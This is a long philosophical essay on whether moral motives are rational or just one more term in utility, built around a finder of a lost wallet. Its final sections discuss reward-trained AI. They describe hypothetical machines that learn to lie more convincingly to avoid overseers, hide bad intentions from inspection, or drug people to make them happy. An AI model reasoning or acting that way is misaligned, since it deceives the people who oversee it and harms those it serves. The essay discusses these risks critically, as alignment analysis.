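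A second argument of Harsanyi's, from 1955, shows exactly where the impartiality comes in. It uses no veil. He assumes that each person's own preferences are rational and that a person's moral preferences are rational too. He also assumes that if somebody prefers one option to another and nobody has the opposite preference, the first option is morally better. From these assumptions he proves that moral preferences must follow a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

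W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

All the weights must be above zero, but they needn't be equal. A man could give himself a weight of 1,000 and everybody else a weight of 1 without breaking any of the three assumptions. Harsanyi rules this out with a fourth assumption, that everyone should be treated equally. This is a moral assumption, and the selfish man will reject it. The equal chance of being anybody plays the same role in the first argument.

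Harsanyi did not claim to have derived morality from rationality alone, and he thought Kant was wrong to believe that anyone who listens to reason must obey moral commands. He thought we can prove only conditional claims, such as that you should follow certain rules if you want to act in a way an impartial and sympathetic observer would approve of. He did not think this limit mattered much in practice, because people can discuss moral questions rationally only if they already share some basic moral commitments.

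At the end of his essay, he suggests that intellectual honesty also requires us to accept that we share a human nature with millions of others, a truth he calls the intellectual basis of social morality. But Hume's sensible knave accepts it too. The knave knows that the owner of the wallet is as real as he is and will suffer as he would, and such knowledge helps him predict what his victims will do.

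Rawls did not expect the veil to convert an egoist either. The people in the original position pursue their own interests, but Rawls was addressing readers who already believe that nobody should be able to tailor the principles of justice to his own advantage. The veil is meant to help them work out what that belief implies. (Rawls later called the pursuit of one's own ends "rational" and the willingness to accept fair terms "reasonable".) So a millionaire who rejects the argument because he knows he is rich has not found a flaw in it, though he may have shown that he doesn't care about fair terms.

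## Recognition of others' claims as the missing ingredient

Rawls thought that a millionaire who refuses to set aside his wealth may be perfectly rational but not reasonable. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he described being reasonable as a separate capacity, a readiness to propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. People draw this distinction in everyday speech when they say that someone's offer was perfectly rational, given his strong bargaining position, but still quite unreasonable.

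Rawls's rational agent need not be selfish. A father who forges a will so that his daughter inherits a house may love her more than himself, but he has no wish to deal with the other heirs as equals on terms they could accept. Rawls thought that rational agents who care only about benefits to themselves are close to psychopathic. Gauthier had tried to derive the reasonable from the rational, but Rawls doubted that anyone could.

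Other philosophers hold, more specifically, that the unreasonable person fails to see that other people have claims on him, and that these claims are reasons for him to act whether or not he feels sympathy. On this view, someone who finds a woman's wallet should hand it in because it belongs to her.

### Kant and the false promise

A man needs money and knows he can't repay a loan, but nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. Kant separates two questions about this promise. One is whether it is prudent. It may well be, though the man should consider what he will lose if people stop trusting him, and he might decide that honesty is the safer habit. The other question is whether it is right, and Kant answers it by examining the man's maxim, the principle on which he acts:

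1. The maxim is "When I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay, knowing that I won't."
2. The man imagines that everyone in need acts this way, as if by a law of nature.
3. In that world nobody would believe such promises, so making one would not get him a loan.
4. He therefore cannot will that his promise should work and also that everyone should act on his maxim.
5. It is wrong to act on a maxim that one cannot will as a universal law.

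One lie leaves the practice of promising almost untouched, and the borrower relies on that, so step 3 is not a prediction that lying will destroy trust. He wants other people to keep their promises while he makes an exception for himself. Kant thinks we do this whenever we knowingly break a moral rule. Hume's sensible knave can fairly be described the same way.

The test works less well for lost wallets. If all finders kept what they found, people would still lose wallets and finders would still get the money, so the maxim doesn't defeat itself. Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means is more useful here. The lender cannot share the borrower's purpose, because he would refuse the loan if he knew about it. Kant thinks attacks on people's property break this principle even more plainly. The finder who keeps the money uses the owner in a way she has had no chance to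 accept or refuse, and the host with the meat stock does the same to his guest.

Kant also considers a prosperous man who harms nobody but never helps anyone. He admits that the human race could survive if everyone were like this, but says the man cannot will it, because he may need help himself one day. This sounds like Narveson's insurance argument, and a rich, proud man might accept that risk. In a footnote on the Golden Rule, Kant remarks that many people would gladly go without others' help if it excused them from helping, which seems to count against his own example.

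### Nagel on tomorrow and other people

The philosopher Thomas Nagel began *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) with prudence, which the wallet-finder already accepts. Suppose a man will have toothache next week unless he sees a dentist today. Nothing hurts yet, but he has a reason to go now, because next week is as real as today. Nagel thought that concern for other people had a similar basis:

1. The present is only one time among others, so a reason I will have next week can give me a reason now.
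2. I am only one person among others who are equally real.
3. If a stranger torments me, I resent it as well as disliking it. I think he has a reason to stop, which is that I am suffering.
4. To the stranger I am just somebody. So I must think that a person's suffering gives a reason to whoever is causing it, regardless of who that person is.
5. Other people's suffering therefore gives me a reason too.

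In *The Reasons We Can Share*, Korsgaard (1993) connects the later steps with the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The person who asks it wants her tormentor to notice what he would think in her place. She needn't be threatening revenge or trying to arouse pity.

A consistent egoist can reject step 3. If someone steals his wallet, he will be annoyed and call the police, but he won't think the thief had a reason to leave it alone, because he believes that everyone, including the thief, has reason to look after himself. According to Thomas, in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, Nagel replied that such a sceptic implicitly commits himself to solipsism, the belief that he is the only conscious being. Nagel's point is that the egoist cannot give his own pain the same practical importance when he thinks of himself simply as one person among many. The charge of solipsism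 is implausible if taken literally, since the knave knows that his victims have feelings. The egoist can answer that he doesn't need to think of himself as one person among many when he decides what to do. The comparison with time doesn't force him to, either, since he will have next week's toothache himself. Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, concludes that Nagel's argument fails and that any argument of its kind must.

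Nagel later narrowed his claim. As Korsgaard explains, he came to think that a man who longs to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to climb it, but that nobody else need have a reason to help him. He still thought pain was different. In *The limits of objectivity*, he imagines a burned patient who understands why his groaning neighbour has a reason to take a painkiller, but asks why he himself has any reason to want his neighbour to have one. Nagel calls the question "crazy". Most people would agree, but someone who sincerely asks it needs to be given an argument. And even if Nagel is right about pain, the owner's wish to have her 100 back may be more like the wish to climb a mountain.

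### Scanlon on what others could reject

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) starts from people who want to be able to justify their conduct to one another. On his account, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden under any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. To apply the test, we ask what objections each affected person could make to a principle permitting the act, then compare them with the objections people could make to forbidding the act.

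Suppose a principle lets finders keep lost property whenever it is safe to do so. Owners can object that they would lose their money and could no longer rely on getting back anything they dropped. If the principle instead requires finders to return things, a finder can object only that he misses a windfall and has to walk to the police station. The owner's objection is stronger, so keeping the wallet is wrong. Robbing the dying man in hospital, whom Gauthier's bargain left out, is wrong for the same reason. He can't reward or punish anybody, but he can reasonably object to a principle that lets people rob him.

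Scanlon compares objections one person at a time rather than adding them up. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now means interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. Suppose Jones would lose 1,000 units of utility by waiting, and each of a million viewers would lose 0.01 from the interruption, or 10,000 in total. Someone who goes by the total would leave Jones there until the match is over. Scanlon holds that we must rescue Jones at once, because no viewer has an objection nearly as strong as his.

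Scanlon's refusal to add up people's objections causes trouble when a rescuer can save either one drowning person or five, since each of the six has an equally strong objection to being left. Scanlon replies that the extra people break the tie, which some critics regard as still a form of adding. Another worry is that the word "reasonably" already contains the moral judgment that the test was supposed to produce. Scanlon can answer that we are often more certain about which of two objections is stronger than about which act is right, as in Jones's case, but this will not help where people disagree about the objections.

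An egoist may ask why he should care whether his conduct is justifiable to anyone. Scanlon doesn't claim that the egoist is irrational. We can still get on with somebody who can't see the point of chess or of Jane Austen's novels, though he is missing something. It affects our relations with somebody much more deeply if he sees no need to justify what he does to us, because he doesn't think we count.

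### A foot on someone's toes

Suppose a man is standing on your foot. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, contrasts two ways of giving him a reason to move. One is to get him to notice your pain and feel sorry for you. He would then see a bad state of affairs that anyone able to end it has a reason to end, and he is well placed to end it because his foot is on yours. You need not speak to him, since a whimper might be enough.

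Or you could tell him to get off. You would be making a demand you believe you have the authority to make. He can accept it as valid only if he accepts that authority and accepts that you may complain if he stays where he is. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, because it depends on what one person can demand of another. He thinks that moral obligations and rights all involve reasons of this kind.

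Darwall's third character is a man who takes great care not to step on other people's feet, and may put this rule above everything else, but denies that he is accountable to anyone for keeping it. He respects rules, but in Darwall's view he does not respect the people he avoids stepping on, and he can't consistently believe that they have a right to that care.

Fear of punishment is also the wrong sort of reason. A sergeant may order a private to do ten press-ups and remind him that disobedience will mean detention. If the private obeys only to avoid detention, he isn't treating the order as having authority. Darwall compares his attitude to the respect a boxer has for his opponent's left jab. The wallet-finder under the camera has the same kind of respect for the law.

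It isn't clear how this works when the person with the claim is absent. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), his main book on the subject, Darwall holds that a demand gives someone a reason he would not otherwise have had. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* argues that this leads to a dilemma when combined with his claim that all moral obligation is second-personal. The owner of the wallet doesn't know who has it and never demands it back. If her demand would create the reason to return it, the person who has it seems to have no reason yet. If he already has one, her demand would only point it out. Darwall can reply that the reason depends on her authority to make the demand, whether or not she gets the chance. That seems right, but Darwall then has to explain where her authority comes from.

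Darwall argues that anyone who addresses a demand to another person presupposes that they both have the authority to make demands of each other. A review in Metapsychology, *The Second-Person Standpoint*, doubts that presupposing this authority explains why anyone is bound by it. The knave can avoid the presupposition by making threats and requests without believing he has a right to anything. Darwall allows that Hobbes's Foole and Hume's knave can accept his analysis of what morality demands but deny that these demands give anyone a genuine reason.

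The table applies all five views to a finder who returns the wallet.

| | From fear of being caught | From sympathy for the owner | Because it belongs to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | Right act, no moral worth | Deserves praise, but has no moral worth | Has moral worth, if he acts from duty |
| Nagel (1970) | He sees only his own reasons | Her interest was a reason even before he felt anything | He treats her reasons as reasons for him |
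| Scanlon | He ignores her objection | He responds to her loss, but perhaps not to whether he can justify himself | He acts as he could justify to her |
| Darwall | A reason of the wrong kind | He sees something bad that he could prevent | He respects her only if he accepts that he answers to her |
| Rawls | Rational | May still be only rational | Reasonable, if he wants to keep fair terms with her |

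### Whether he has a reason he doesn't feel

All these views except Rawls's and Scanlon's try to show that the finder has a reason that would still apply if his wants changed. Bernard Williams denied that there are such reasons. In an essay reprinted in *Moral Luck* (1981), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if he could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from motives he already has. Philosophers call reasons of this kind internal, and call a reason external if it would apply to someone whatever his motives were.

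Williams accepted that a false belief can make someone wrong about his reasons. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the petrol in a bottle he thinks contains gin. Williams also counted loyalties and ideals among a person's motives, along with appetites. But he held that a reason must be something the person could act on. If the finder could come to care about the owner's claim by thinking clearly about what he already values, he has an internal reason to return the wallet. If he couldn't, Williams thought that telling him he has a reason was bluff, though we can still call him dishonest or cruel.

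One reply is that recognising a fact can produce a new motive. In *The Status of Altruism*, Ross (1983) reports Nagel's claim that awareness of the harm an act will do can itself move somebody to refrain, without depending on a particular desire that he might have lacked. When we say afterwards that he wanted to avoid the harm, we may just be describing the effect of his awareness. Korsgaard has also argued that Williams's requirement shows only that reasons must be able to move people in so far as they are rational. If sound deliberation includes taking others' claims into account, the finder could reach the right decision by deliberating. The dispute is therefore about what sound deliberation includes, and Williams's argument doesn't settle that. But it does mean that anyone who calls the knave irrational has to say which rule of reasoning he broke.

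Philippa Foot made a similar point in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). A hypothetical imperative tells people what to do if they have a certain end, as in "If you want to catch the train, leave now." Kant held that moral commands are categorical, so they apply whatever one's ends are. Foot compared them with rules of etiquette. Etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person invitation, even from somebody who thinks etiquette is silly, but he may have no reason to obey. Likewise, the finder is still dishonest if he has no interest in honesty, but this doesn't make him irrational.

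Kant objects that we can escape a hypothetical command by giving up the end it serves. Foot accepted this and thought that decent people could serve justice like volunteers in an army, without believing they had been conscripted. People often stay loyal to a cause for life, and telling someone about to desert that he is being irrational seems unlikely to stop him. A defender of claims can answer that etiquette is a poor comparison, since the owner of a wallet is entitled to complain and to get it back. But Foot could agree and still ask why the owner's entitlement gives the finder a reason to return it. She later abandoned her position, arguing in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that someone who disregards justice is defective in practical reasoning, because human beings need justice to live well.

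### Korsgaard's answer to the amoralist

An amoralist understands that the wallet belongs to somebody else and asks why he should care. Korsgaard tried to answer him in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) by starting from what he must accept in order to act for reasons at all. In outline:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. They answer by relying on some conception of themselves, such as being a parent, a doctor or a loyal friend, that makes their lives worth living to them.
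3. They need such conceptions because they are human beings who have to act for reasons. Anyone who treats the resulting reasons as real must therefore value their own humanity.
4. Reasons are public, like the meanings of words, so nobody can treat humanity as a source of reasons only in his own case.
5. Anyone who acts for reasons must therefore value humanity in other people.

In support of step 4, Korsgaard points out that if you call someone's name in the street, he stops. He may ignore you and walk on, but he has to decide to, because he can't hear your words as mere noise. She thinks other people's reasons affect us in much the same way.

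The amoralist should object here. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to help him do it. The knave can understand the owner's reasons in the same way. Korsgaard needs reasons to be public in the sense that everyone must act on them, but they may be public only in the sense that everyone can understand them. In a reply published in the same book, the philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a problem with the earlier steps. A member of the Mafia may live by a code of strength and honour that requires him to hurt people, and he may feel as deeply bound by it as others feel bound by morality. Korsgaard answered that further reflection would lead him to give up the role, but this is true only if step 4 works.

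Korsgaard's 1993 article suggests a weaker position. She argues that values are "intersubjective", neither private to one person nor independent of everyone. On this view, the owner's loss gives others a reason because it is bad for the owner and because of the attitude people take towards one another. This explains how people who recognise each other share reasons. But the amoralist does not take that attitude, and the article gives him no obvious reason to start.

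So Korsgaard has not shown that the amoralist contradicts himself. As Zarpentine observes, rational amoralists apparently have no rational defect and simply do not care about morality's requirements, which threatens any theory that treats those requirements as demands of reason. It is also a little odd to want an answer that would satisfy the amoralist. H. A. Prichard warned in 1912 that philosophers who try to prove that duty serves our interests give us a motive for acting well without showing that we ought to. If Korsgaard persuaded the finder that honesty served his interests, he would have the same kind of motive to be honest as he has when a camera is watching him.

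### Duty without warmth

Kant's praise for acting from duty has struck many readers as cold. He describes a man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy, and says that his help is "amiable" but has no true moral worth. Grief then destroys the man's sympathy, and he helps anyway because it is his duty. Kant says that his action now has genuine moral worth for the first time. He adds that someone who is indifferent to others' suffering by temperament, but helps them from duty, could have a higher worth than a naturally kind person.

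Michael Stocker gave the best-known modern version of the complaint in 1976. In his example, you are bored and lonely in hospital when Smith comes to see you. You thank him for his friendship, and are disappointed when he explains that he is only doing his duty. Williams made a similar criticism of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. If the man stops to ask whether morality permits him to choose his wife, Williams says, he has "one thought too many".

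Kant's defenders reply that he removed the man's sympathy to make his sense of duty easier to see. He didn't say that people should get rid of their sympathy. Barbara Herman adds that duty need not be what moves a person to act. It can instead stop him when affection would lead him to do wrong. Her example is a kind man who sees someone struggling late at night with a heavy parcel at the back door of an art museum. Sympathy alone would lead him to help carry it. A person who also cares about duty might first wonder whether he was helping a thief.

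This answers much of the complaint. Smith can visit because he likes you and still be someone who would have come during a quarrel. It also suggests that the feeling and the recognition have different roles, so a friend who has only one of them lacks something. But Herman's reading is hard to reconcile with Kant's remark that the sympathetic man's help has no moral worth, since that man may never have met a thief or done anything wrong.

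### Where claims and concern part

Suppose the wallet belongs to a neighbour the finder has hated for years. Her loss of 150 gives him a little pleasure, so he gives it a weight of −0.2. With no risk of discovery, keeping the wallet is worth 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 130 to him, more than if it belonged to a stranger. Telling him to care more about her may do no good. Kant argues that feelings can't be commanded, so the biblical command to love one's enemies must mean doing good to them even when we dislike them. On this view, the finder may still hate his neighbour, but he must return her wallet.

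A finder who bears a rich man no ill will still cannot feel much about his losing 20 he would hardly notice, so the finder has little reason to return the money out of concern. If the owner has a claim to the money, the finder has a reason to return it that is just as strong when the loss is small. The children whom Sheri overtook on the waiting list also had claims, although the participants in Batson's experiment had heard nothing to make them sympathize with those children.

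A person can also give up a claim. Suppose the finder traces the wallet to the pensioner carrying her rent, and she tells him to keep the money, perhaps out of pride or because she likes him. On Darwall's account, he doesn't wrong her by keeping it, because a person with a claim has the standing to release others from it. But the money is still worth 400 to her. A finder who gives her welfare a weight of 0.5 values keeping it at 100 − 0.5 × 400 = −100, so out of kindness he will try to make her take it back, though he no longer owes it to her.

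Some beings have no standing to make demands. Kant classes beings without reason as things that have value only as means. For Darwall, the authority to make demands depends on being able to hold oneself and others responsible, which a baby can't do. Both can find other grounds for treating babies and animals well, and a parent can make demands on a baby's behalf. But a man who steps on a dog's paw should move his foot because he is hurting the dog, and he doesn't need to think that the dog has the authority to order him off.

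## Whether a moral motive is one more term in an agent's utility

A man who takes his foot off a dog's paw because he wants it to stop hurting is doing what he wants. So is a finder who hands in a wallet because it belongs to someone else, if he wants to respect her claim more than he wants the money. Some people infer that both men are selfish:

1. When someone acts deliberately, he does what he most wants, given what he believes.
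2. What he most wants is whatever has the highest expected utility for him.
3. So everybody always pursues his own utility.
4. Anyone who always pursues his own utility is selfish.
5. So everybody is selfish.

If a moral motive is just one more term in an agent's utility, the prudent rule-follower and the moral person differ only in their tastes. Batson could test the idea that people help in order to end their own discomfort, but no experiment could count against this argument, because any act would count as selfish under it.

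### Butler's answer

The classic reply comes from the English clergyman Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). He grants that every desire belongs to the person who has it, and that the pleasure of satisfying it is that person's own. We could call all such desires self-love, but then we would need new words for the obvious difference between a man who calmly works out what will benefit him and one who ruins himself to save a friend or take revenge on an enemy. Both follow their own inclinations, but the first man wants his own good, while the second wants his friend's good or his enemy's harm.

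Butler's distinction shows that the argument goes wrong by using "own utility" in two senses. In step 3, a person's "own utility" means the ranking that guides his choices, whatever he cares about, but in step 4 it means his own benefit. Pursuing the first doesn't imply pursuing the second.

Butler also argues that pleasure usually depends on a desire for something else. Eating food gives us more pleasure than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food. A friend's recovery pleases a man only if he already wanted his friend to get well. This isn't true of every pleasure, since the smell of a rose can please someone who had no desire to smell anything. But the argument is a good reply to anyone who cites the warm feeling after a kind act as proof that the act was selfish.

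Butler thinks benevolence is no more opposed to self-love than ambition or revenge is, because all three aim at something other than one's own happiness. A man who destroys himself to hurt an enemy is then as disinterested as one who does it to save a friend, so being unselfish in this sense does not make someone moral.

What a desire is for also affects what people do. Suppose keeping someone's money would bother two men equally, as much as losing 80. Each finds a wallet holding 100, nobody will find out who took it, and a pill costing 5 would stop him from ever feeling guilty about keeping the money. If he wants to avoid guilt, he should take the pill and keep the money, which leaves him 95 better off. If he wants the owner to have her money back, the pill is no use to him, because she would be just as poor after he took the pill.

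### Sympathy and commitment

Gintis and Helbing (2015), in *Homo Socialis*, offer sociologists a broader version of rational decision theory that rejects the selfish "economic man" of older models. In their framework, a person can have preferences about fairness, honesty and other people's welfare as well as money, and she trades these off against one another. An experiment by the economists James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) provides some evidence that people do this. Students divided tokens with an anonymous partner, and the experimenters varied what each token was worth to the giver and the receiver. Nearly all the students chose as if they were maximising a stable utility function, though many gave money away.

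Sen (1977) argued in *Rational Fools* that this sort of extension works for one kind of unselfish motive and fails for another. Suppose you learn that a government tortures its prisoners. If the knowledge makes you ill, Sen calls your reaction sympathy, because your own welfare depends on how the prisoners fare. If you feel no worse off but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, he calls that commitment. A person acts from commitment when, for example, she chooses something she believes will leave her with less welfare than she could have had.

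Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this is unfair. When asked, he says he would have taken the small apple himself, and the second boy replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, the reply is fair, because he has the result he wanted. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment. He would have thought it was the decent thing to do, even though it would leave him worse off, and he expected the other boy to think so too.

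Economists can account for sympathy by letting one person's welfare depend on another's, as the finder's did when he gave weight to the owner's loss. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, notes that sympathy threatens orthodox rational choice theory less than commitment does. Sen even calls action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, since helping others then makes the helper better off. Butler would agree only if the helper acted for that reason. In Hume's example, a devoted mother would have been happier if her child had recovered, but that was not why she nursed him.

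Commitment is more awkward for economists because it separates what people choose from what is good for them. Sen later gave the example of an airline passenger who pulls down his window blind so his neighbour can play a computer game. The passenger would rather have the sun, and he thinks the game is a waste of time. Sen concluded that people can act on something other than their own goals. The philosopher Philip Pettit found this mysterious, since whatever moved the passenger to lower the blind seems to have become one of his goals. Pettit is probably right about the word "goal". But an economist would still be wrong to infer from the passenger's choice that he is better off with the blind down.

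Some of the disagreement is therefore about words. In *Rational Fools*, Sen writes that none of his criticisms depends on how we define rationality, and that the main issue is whether people pursue their self-interest in each act. Gintis and Helbing agree with him that people don't always do this. The remaining disagreement is about whether it helps to call a commitment a preference.

### A theory that fits any behaviour

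Sen also gives the example of a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered slices of 100, 150 and 200 grams, he takes the 150. If someone else has already eaten the 200-gram slice, he takes the 100 and leaves the 150. An observer who describes the slices only by weight will think his preferences are inconsistent.

Isaac (1997), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, uses this case to show that economists must know people's moral and social norms before they can describe their choices. Once the observer knows the rule, she can list "150 grams" and "150 grams, and the largest slice on the plate" as different options, and the guest's choices are consistent again. Isaac thinks economists should account for moral motives in this way. He is more doubtful that this works for people who follow a rule regardless of features of the situation that might justify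 an exception, because they may not be maximising anything.

Isaac admits that his approach makes puzzling behaviour too easy to explain, because once economists allow new sources of utility, they can always invent another one. The Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth had said that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Isaac thinks this is false, but he sees its appeal, since it limited the motives economists could use to explain behaviour.

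In *A Trojan Horse for Sociology?*, his reply to Gintis and Helbing, Hodgson (2015) centrally argues that no evidence could ever prove that someone fails to maximise any utility function. If an experiment seems to show somebody preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a defender of utility theory can say that the two Zs were not quite the same, because the person met them at different times or in different moods. This defence is always available, because no two situations are exactly alike. Hodgson doesn't call the theory a tautology, since someone might really fail to maximise any utility function.

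Hodgson also objects that the theory is too general. The economist Gordon Tullock applied the same general type of utility function to organisms from bacteria to bears, and a theory that fits bacteria can hardly explain what is distinctive about a person who keeps a promise. Gintis and Helbing partly agree, saying that their model "expresses but does not explain individual preferences". Hodgson replies that they can't say only this and also claim that people trade honesty against money, because that is a claim about how people decide.

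Hodgson's deeper objection is that moral judgments differ in kind from preferences. Following the philosophers J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce, he holds that moral judgments are meant to apply to people whatever they want. A woman who dislikes fish doesn't object to others eating it, and she would order it herself if she came to like it. But if she thinks murder is wrong, she believes it is wrong for everybody, and that it would still be wrong for her if she developed a taste for it. Hodgson thinks most of us would refrain from murder even in a country that never punished it.

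An economist can put all this into a utility function by giving the second woman a low utility both for murders she would commit now and for those she would commit after losing her scruples. But he has to learn of her attitude first, and the function then adds nothing to what he has learned, so Hodgson seems right on this point.

He is less convincing when he says that people who always end up maximising their own utility cannot be truly altruistic or moral. This is step 4 of the argument for universal selfishness, and Butler's answer applies to it. If a utility function only expresses what people choose, as Gintis and Helbing say, then maximising it is compatible with any motive, including altruistic and moral ones.

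The complaint that no evidence could refute the theory also applies only to utility theory in general. An economist who says exactly what goes into the utility function, and keeps it the same from one case to the next, makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

### Acting as if everyone did the same

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a function of this kind in *Homo Moralis* (2013). Let x be what an agent does, y what her partner does, and π(x, y) her own payoff. Her utility is

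U = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

The first part is her actual payoff, and the second is the payoff she would get if her partner acted as she does. The weight on the second part, κ, runs from 0, for a purely self-interested agent, to 1, for someone who asks only what would happen if everyone did the same.

Take the two traders who exchange sealed parcels, with the same payoffs as before (3 each if both are honest, 1 each if both cheat, 5 and 0 if only one cheats). Suppose the partner is honest. An honest trader then gets 3, and would also get 3 if everyone did likewise, so honesty is worth 3 to her whatever her κ. Cheating is worth

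(1 − κ) × 5 + κ × 1 = 5 − 4κ

She is honest if this is at most 3, which requires κ to be at least 1/2. An altruist who weights her partner's payoff by a compares 3 + 3a for honesty with 5 + 0a for cheating, so she is honest if a is at least 2/3.

The same calculation for a partner who cheats has an odd result:

| | Universaliser is honest if κ is at least | Altruist is honest if a is at least |
|---|---|---|
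| Partner is honest | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Partner cheats | 1/3 | 1/4 |

A universaliser and an altruist, each with a weight of 0.4, both cheat honest partners and are honest with cheats, because cheating an honest trader brings in an extra 2 and cheating a cheat only an extra 1. Most people would do the opposite. Neither formula includes the willingness to keep fair terms *provided others do*, which Rawls called being reasonable and Gauthier built into his constrained maximiser.

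The universaliser and the altruist are easier to tell apart when one person's act makes no difference. Suppose that cutting across a lawn is worth 1 to a student. A single walker leaves no mark, but if everyone crosses, the grass dies and each student loses 4. An altruist's crossing harms nobody, so she walks across however much she cares about the others. If we extend the formula to the whole college in the simplest way, crossing is worth (1 − κ) × 1 + κ × (1 − 4), or 1 − 4κ, to the universaliser. She keeps off the grass if her κ is above 1/4.

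Alger and Weibull also proved that natural selection favours such preferences when people can't see one another's preferences but tend to interact with people who share their own, which might explain where these preferences come from. The stable value of κ equals the strength of this tendency. For siblings who each take their preferences from one parent at random, that value would be 1/2, which is just enough for honest trading.

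This is a strong example for the view that a moral motive can be a term in utility. The second part of the formula contains no sanction and no concern for the partner. It isn't prudence either, since the agent knows her partner won't copy her and so doesn't expect to receive the payoff she is considering. She resembles the man in Kant's example of the false promise, who has to ask whether he could will that everybody act as he does.

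But Kant did not think the answer should depend on the size of the loan. A universaliser with a κ of 0.6 is honest when cheating would bring in 5. If the prize rises to 8, cheating is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.8 to her, so she cheats. Only an agent whose κ is exactly 1 is unaffected by the size of the prize.

### Machines that maximise a reward

Computer scientists face the same question when they try to build a machine that acts morally. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, gets a number called a reward after each, and learns the policy that collects the most reward over time. The obvious plan is to add a term for good conduct to the reward.

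Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, think that counting a moral motive as one more term in an agent's utility can confuse two standards that should be kept separate. They suggest treating the ordinary reward as if it were the machine's self-interest. The best behaviour by that standard may be morally bad, so morality needs its own reward function. They criticise an experiment in which researchers tried to teach a program playing a version of Pac-Man not to eat ghosts, although eating one earned 200 points. The program learned one policy from the points and another from demonstrations, and an algorithm switched between them. But the rewards inferred from the demonstrations mixed points with the intended moral penalties, so Knoks and Slavkovik see no basis for calling any of the resulting behaviour moral.

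They also object to putting all moral considerations into one number. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you see a child drowning. You should save the child, but you still owe your friend an apology, because the promise mattered too, though less than the child's life. If saving the child counts for 100 and breaking the promise counts for −5, the total is 95, the same as for a rescue that counts for 95 and breaks no promise. A machine that had learned only the total could not determine which case called for an apology.

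A separate moral function doesn't solve everything. In another program Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, the "true ethical utility function" gives a reward of 3 for killing three people in one state of the world and 1 for baking them a cake in the other. The program learns to ask which state it is in before acting. It has a moral standard in their sense, but the standard is absurd. Designers also have to decide what happens when the two functions conflict. If they combine them in a weighted sum, they are back to a single number. A third team ranked several values in a strict order, and its program satisfied the highest first. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this but point out that a fixed order can't be right either, since a promise may matter more than somebody's welfare in one situation and less in another.

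A separate moral function would not remove Byrnes's worry that a powerful optimiser turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Suppose a machine gains 10 from a lie and loses 50 if its overseers catch it. On average, it gains from lying when the chance of detection is below 0.2. The designers hope the machine will stop lying, but it can do just as well by learning to lie more convincingly. Byrnes adds in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that a machine rewarded for making people happy might drug them.

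Byrnes believes that human brains learn from rewards too, which raises the question of why people aren't all like that. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he argues that one human reward, which he calls Approval Reward, is very unusual. We feel good when someone we are dealing with seems pleased with us, and the feeling spreads to situations in which we only imagine what she would think. Because our brains can respond to our own thoughts and plans, we can feel proud of an honest intention that nobody else will know about. If a robot's owner secretly pressed a reward button whenever he saw it following a rule, the robot would instead learn to want him to notice it following rules.

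If Byrnes is right, a moral motive (or something close to one) is one more term in the reward, but a special one because it depends on the agent's own thoughts as well as on what others see. His account of the brain is still a hypothesis, and he says nobody yet knows how to build such a reward into a machine.

Readers of Byrnes's essays have raised several objections, some about language models. Byrnes exempts current models because they learn mainly by imitating people, but he thinks imitation can't take a machine far beyond what people already know, and that going further will involve searching for actions that achieve its goals. One reader replied that a perfect imitator would also imitate how people invent things, along with their social instincts. Byrnes answered that a model might imitate a person before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics without being able to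 imitate how that person learned it. Readers also pointed out that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning to train language models. If so, imitation may offer less protection than it did.

Another reader doubted that ruthlessness would be advantageous. He thought he would lose his friends if he exploited them whenever it was safe, because people read one another well and lies are hard to keep consistent. Developers can inspect a machine much more closely than people can read one another. Gauthier made the same argument about translucent agents. Byrnes replies that lying is tiring mainly for people who mind doing it, and that a machine trained to show no bad intentions may only learn to hide them. Others suggested that developers could keep training a machine to have good character for as long as it kept learning, but Byrnes expects its pursuit of its main objective to outweigh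 that training. Both sides are predicting the behaviour of machines that don't exist yet.

### Loopholes and prices

The guilt pill and the undetected lie are the same kind of loophole. In each case the moral term measures something that usually goes with good conduct, such as an easy conscience or a clean record, and the agent finds an easier way to get it. Approval Reward may have a loophole as well. A reader of Byrnes's essay reported that he had replaced the imaginary person whose approval he sought with a fictional character. He said he then began to feel proud of doing things that benefited him, and the deaths of people he loved hardly affected him. One man's account of his own mind is weak evidence, but it is plausible that people who can choose whose approval to seek will choose someone lenient.

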